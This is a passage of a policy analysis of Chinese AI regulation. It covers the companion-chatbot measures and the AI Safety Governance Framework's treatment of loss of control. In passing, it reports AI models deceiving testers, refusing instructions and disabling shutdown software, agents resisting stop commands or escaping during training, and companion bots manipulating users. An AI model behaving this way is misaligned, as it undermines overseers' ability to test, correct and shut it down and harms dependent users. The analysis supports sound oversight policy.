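| May 2026 | | Opinions on agents name "operational loss of control" |
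| July 2026 | Measures take effect | Standards authority approves work on a mandatory agent standard |
| September 2026 | | Framework 3.0 describes actual cases |

### Companion chatbots

The harm from companion chatbots was easy for officials to see. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces, in which over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI and about as many said they would rather chat with an AI than with real people. The family of an 84-year-old woman in Hubei discovered that she was spending ten hours a day with an AI character she had fallen in love with. The market was worth about 50 billion yuan (US$7 billion) in 2025, and forecasters expected it to exceed 120 billion yuan by 2027.

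The CAC took comments on its draft until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the final text came out 75 days later.

| Article | Duty or penalty |
|---|---|
| 8 | Do not flatter users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer; do not manipulate their emotions to make them take unreasonable decisions |
| 10 | Do not design a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or cause addiction |
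| 13 | Comfort users who show extreme emotions; if life or health is in danger, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| 14 | Offer minors no virtual partners or relatives; get parental consent for users under 14; provide modes for minors with time limits and parental controls |
| 18 and 19 | Warn users who seem dependent; remind everyone after two hours of continuous use; make it easy to leave |
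| 22 | Assess safety at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users |
| 30 | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension; fines of 10,000–100,000 yuan, or 100,000–200,000 yuan if a violation harms life or health |

The agencies relaxed the rules for industry between the draft and the final text but strengthened protections for minors. AI Safety in China reports that the agencies narrowed the scope from all human-like AI to services with continuous emotional interaction, dropped the requirement for a person to take over in emergencies, and added childcare to the list of encouraged uses. For minors, they replaced a single protected mode with several for different ages and banned virtual partners and relatives completely.

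The largest companies reacted before any reported penalty. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qwen closed its own on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to its sister app Maoxiang. These closures are better evidence of deterrence than of enforcement, although Roeingh treats them as proof that China enforced the measures. Adults lost their companions too, even though the ban on virtual partners covers only minors. The companies probably found it easier to take their general assistants out of the regulation's scope than to check the ages of hundreds of millions of users.

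Protection is weaker in the apps that remain. According to Maoxiang's privacy policy, ByteDance "may" verify a user's age, and the app can rely on users to identify themselves as minors. A child can also borrow an adult's identity number. The duty to protect minors is binding, but a provider could comply with much of it only on paper.

### Loss of control from Framework 1.0 to 3.0

In July 2024 a major Communist Party policy document called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", according to the Carnegie Endowment. That September, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which lists loss of control last in its catalogue of risks, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The entry describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans.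 None of the four principles in that version concerns human control.

Version 2.0 added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to this scenario and a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert later explained on the CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 also added an appendix on trustworthy AI with human control at the top. Sheehan and Singer point out that it recommended people keep the final decision at critical stages.

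In version 3.0, TC260 no longer treats loss of control as only a future danger. It lists deceiving testers and refusing instructions among the inherent risks of today's models, and describes cases that have already occurred. In the preface, it says that AI has begun to improve itself, and urges vigilance in case the technology advances beyond people's ability to predict and control it. It recommends almost the same means of preventing loss of control as Xi Jinping did in his July speech, as quoted by MIRI.

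The guidance has also become more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the Framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 3.0 adds five levels of risk and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new technology under supervision and may be exempt from some liability (OhmyNews). The law scholar Wen Yuheng describes the annual updates as governing in small, quick steps.

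However, TC260's main priority has not changed. Version 1.0 of the Framework called on readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and version 3.0 still calls innovation the first task. The standards have developed more slowly than the Framework. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. But the first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

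### Threats to political and social order

One explanation is that officials act first on threats to political and social order. Many binding rules fit this explanation because they concentrate on what people read, how they organise and how families live. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules. The filing duty depends on a service's power to influence opinion or mobilise people, and the national standard requires more test questions on political content and discrimination than on everything else.

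The CAC's leadership also gives it an obvious reason to regulate speech first. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

The companion measures fit too, if officials see virtual partners as a threat to family life. Roeingh reports that observers connect the measures with China's falling birth rate, though they are inferring this motive. TC260 had already warned in version 1.0 of the Framework that AI could change traditional views on fertility and disturb the social order. However, Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a CAC official who described the aim as sound development and regulated use. The protections for children and suicidal users also make sense without concern about birth rates.

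Loss of control is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, so a government concerned mainly with its own power should have legislated early. Officials may have waited because the danger seemed remote. But allowing for that makes the explanation hard to test, because almost any harm can be called a threat to order once officials act on it.

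Hacking is a better test case because it directly threatens government systems. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI attack tools, but the filing tests still don't cover hacking.

### Growth and rivalry with the United States

Officials may instead hold back rules that would slow growth or help the United States. If so, final texts should be milder than drafts, and the most expensive duties for leading developers should stay voluntary. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written in early 2024, Angela Huyue Zhang argues that American chip restrictions and China's weak economy both made the government less willing to impose strict rules. TC260 lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk in versions 1.0 and 3.0 because such controls can cut off supplies of chips and software.

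The changes to the companion draft and two state media articles from April 2026 support this explanation. According to AI Safety in China, one article argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified AI law, and the other that a systematic law was "not advisable". Both expressed concern that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

Yet the government restricted companion services even though forecasters expected the market to grow by about 55% a year. It also makes developers spend many hours testing for political content. So protecting business in general can't be the whole explanation. Companion services may have been easier to restrict because they matter less than the most capable models to the technological competition with the United States.

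The Chinese government is willing to recommend tests for dangerous abilities but slow to attach consequences to them. This may be because a bad result could lead officials to delay a model that competes with American ones. The expense of testing is a weaker explanation, since the tests would be cheap compared with training a leading model.

### What regulators can measure

Regulators need a way to check compliance, which may explain why some rules become binding before others. If so, duties with clear numbers should become binding before those that need difficult judgments. The height of an AI label, the two-hour reminder and the user thresholds for companion services fit this prediction. Sheehan and Singer describe AI safety measurement as an immature science in China and elsewhere.

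In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, acknowledges that there is still no regular expert testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails. Wang's centre helped to write version 3.0 of the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Wang's admission also counts against this explanation. The national standard already requires providers to look for backdoors, so officials asked for the check without waiting for a mature test. The companion measures go further by banning excessive flattery and emotional manipulation, although there is no agreed way to measure either. Roeingh finds that even the term "sustained emotional interaction", which determines whether the measures cover a service, remains vague.

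The existence of a test has also not been enough for officials to require it. CAICT measured in 2025 how readily coding models would help an attacker, and Fangcun AI counted how often an agent disabled its shutdown software, but officials have made neither test compulsory.

Officials could count the people affected by companion chatbots, for example by surveying children for signs of dependence. Nobody can yet count victims of a runaway Chinese model. If visible harm is what prompts officials to legislate, better tests of models may not produce a law by themselves, though they would still help once officials had decided to make one.

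### Divided agencies and local governments

Each agency has its own mandate, so a new risk may not clearly belong to any of them. If this explains the difference, rules should come quickly for harms that an existing regulator already handles and slowly for dangers that need several kinds of expertise. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models often have no power over their release. No single body in China has both the skills to judge a frontier model and authority across all the fields it affects.

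AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a platform for engaging with foreigners rather than a system of supervision. Some of its member institutions test models, but Asia Society has found no sign that they work with the police and security bodies that would be needed for classified tests.

Divided agencies can still produce binding law. The five agencies that jointly issued the companion measures included the planning commission and the industry ministry (Latham & Watkins), which both have reasons to promote AI. The five could agree quickly because the CAC already regulated online content and the protection of minors. Several agencies also issued the opinions on agents, but none of them had long experience of testing autonomous systems. The United States has a similar problem, since CAISI can evaluate models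 but cannot stop a release.

Cheng and Lim (2025) found that local governments steer AI companies mainly with subsidies, tax breaks and grants, combined with selective oversight. Their paper, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents and case studies of firms such as Baidu and Huawei. A city that has paid to attract a developer has a reason not to drive it away with penalties. This would help explain why published enforcement varies so much from place to place, although Cheng and Lim did not compare penalties between cities.

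Two risks are too few to show which of these explanations is right, but the evidence suggests that officials make a rule quickly when they can point to people already harmed, a regulator already handles similar harm, and the remedy does not slow progress on the most capable models. Emotional dependence met all three conditions, while loss of control met none.

### How strict is the system?

Zhang thinks Chinese AI rules are laxer in practice than they look. She argues that they mainly show companies and investors what the leadership wants and help ministries, local governments and firms work towards it. In her view, the Interim Measures and several local AI laws strongly signalled support for growth but offered "little protective value" to the public. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to commit to strict regulation.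 She warns that this leniency could leave regulation lagging until accidents or even disasters happen.

Sheehan's account of launch delays and heavy testing shows that complying with the rules takes companies time and money. Zhang does not deny this, since she calls the pre-launch assessment a licensing requirement. The burden would weaken her argument only if it gave the public much protection, but Sheehan says that most of the compliance work goes into political and social content.

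The companion measures are a stronger objection because they came after Zhang's article and include specific protections for children. Roeingh concludes that European law protected users of companion chatbots less well on several points, at least until the European Commission proposed new rules for children in September 2026. Zhang's description now seems too broad for these chatbots but still fits catastrophic risk.

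Cheng and Lim's work suggests that a government can influence companies even if it rarely punishes them. Grants and minority shareholdings with board seats also give officials influence, and companies in turn help shape the rules. Sheehan's evidence shows that this cooperation has limits, because a company cannot lawfully negotiate an exemption from filing a public chatbot. The two accounts are compatible if the central regulator controls access to the market while local governments use money to encourage companies to grow. But subsidies will not make models safer unless officials attach safety conditions to them.

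Madeline Carr, a professor at University College London, views the Chinese system more favourably and argues that it already does much of what others propose. The rules on testing before release, labels and incident reports give her claim good support. The investor Kevin Xu said on the ChinaTalk podcast that China had much more experience of regulating AI than the United States. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider their country's system fairly comprehensive.

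How China and the United States compare depends on whether one looks at the procedure or at what officials test. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, so that security agencies can test its hacking abilities. China requires providers to give officials access before launch, but its filing tests do not cover hacking and so do not protect against that danger. Carr's argument is therefore strong on institutions, while Zhang's doubts apply to how the government uses them.

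### How guidance on catastrophic risk could become a duty

Of the dangerous abilities, hacking is the most likely to come under enforced rules first. Officials could add cyber tests to the standard they use to judge filings, without waiting for an AI law. They would need a pass mark for each dangerous ability instead of the current average across all risks. The duty to file should also depend on what a model can do rather than on its influence over public opinion. The companion measures show that the CAC can write new triggers, such as a number of users or a major technical change.

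Officials would then have to decide what happens when a model fails. Sheehan expects them to release a model that is very good at hacking in stages, first to the government, then to selected companies and finally to everyone. This would give operators of critical systems time to fix flaws. For the first stages to work, the developer would have to keep the weights private. Officials would also need the authority to extend a stage when the developer wanted to move to the next one.

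Chinese officials may soon have to decide whether to stop the release of a model because of its dangerous hacking ability. In July 2026 a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected this in February 2027. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it said the delay was its own decision. A published order to delay a comparable model would show that officials had begun to treat such ability as a reason to stop a release.

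Someone with authority would also have to run or check the tests. Asia Society suggests that talks with the United States could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members. In the CNR report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. For this combination to work for catastrophic risks, the CAC would have to choose the outside testers and keep the right to repeat a test, because a developer under pressure to launch has an interest in a lenient test.

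The planned mandatory standard on agents is the nearest opportunity to make rules on loss of control binding. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A useful clause would require a stop command that works even when the agent tries to resist it, and a test of that command that an inspector can repeat. Without such a clause, the standard could cover only permissions and data leaks.

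The companion measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, which a leading developer would hardly notice, so a fine large enough to matter would probably have to come from a statute. Most companies would care more about a delayed launch, and the CAC can already delay the launch of services offered to the public.

A standard for public products would not cover an agent that escapes while its developer is still training it. Under the present rules, only ethics committees review a project that early. The ministries could require these committees to see the results of a shutdown test before training continues, and set a penalty for developers that ignore a failed test.
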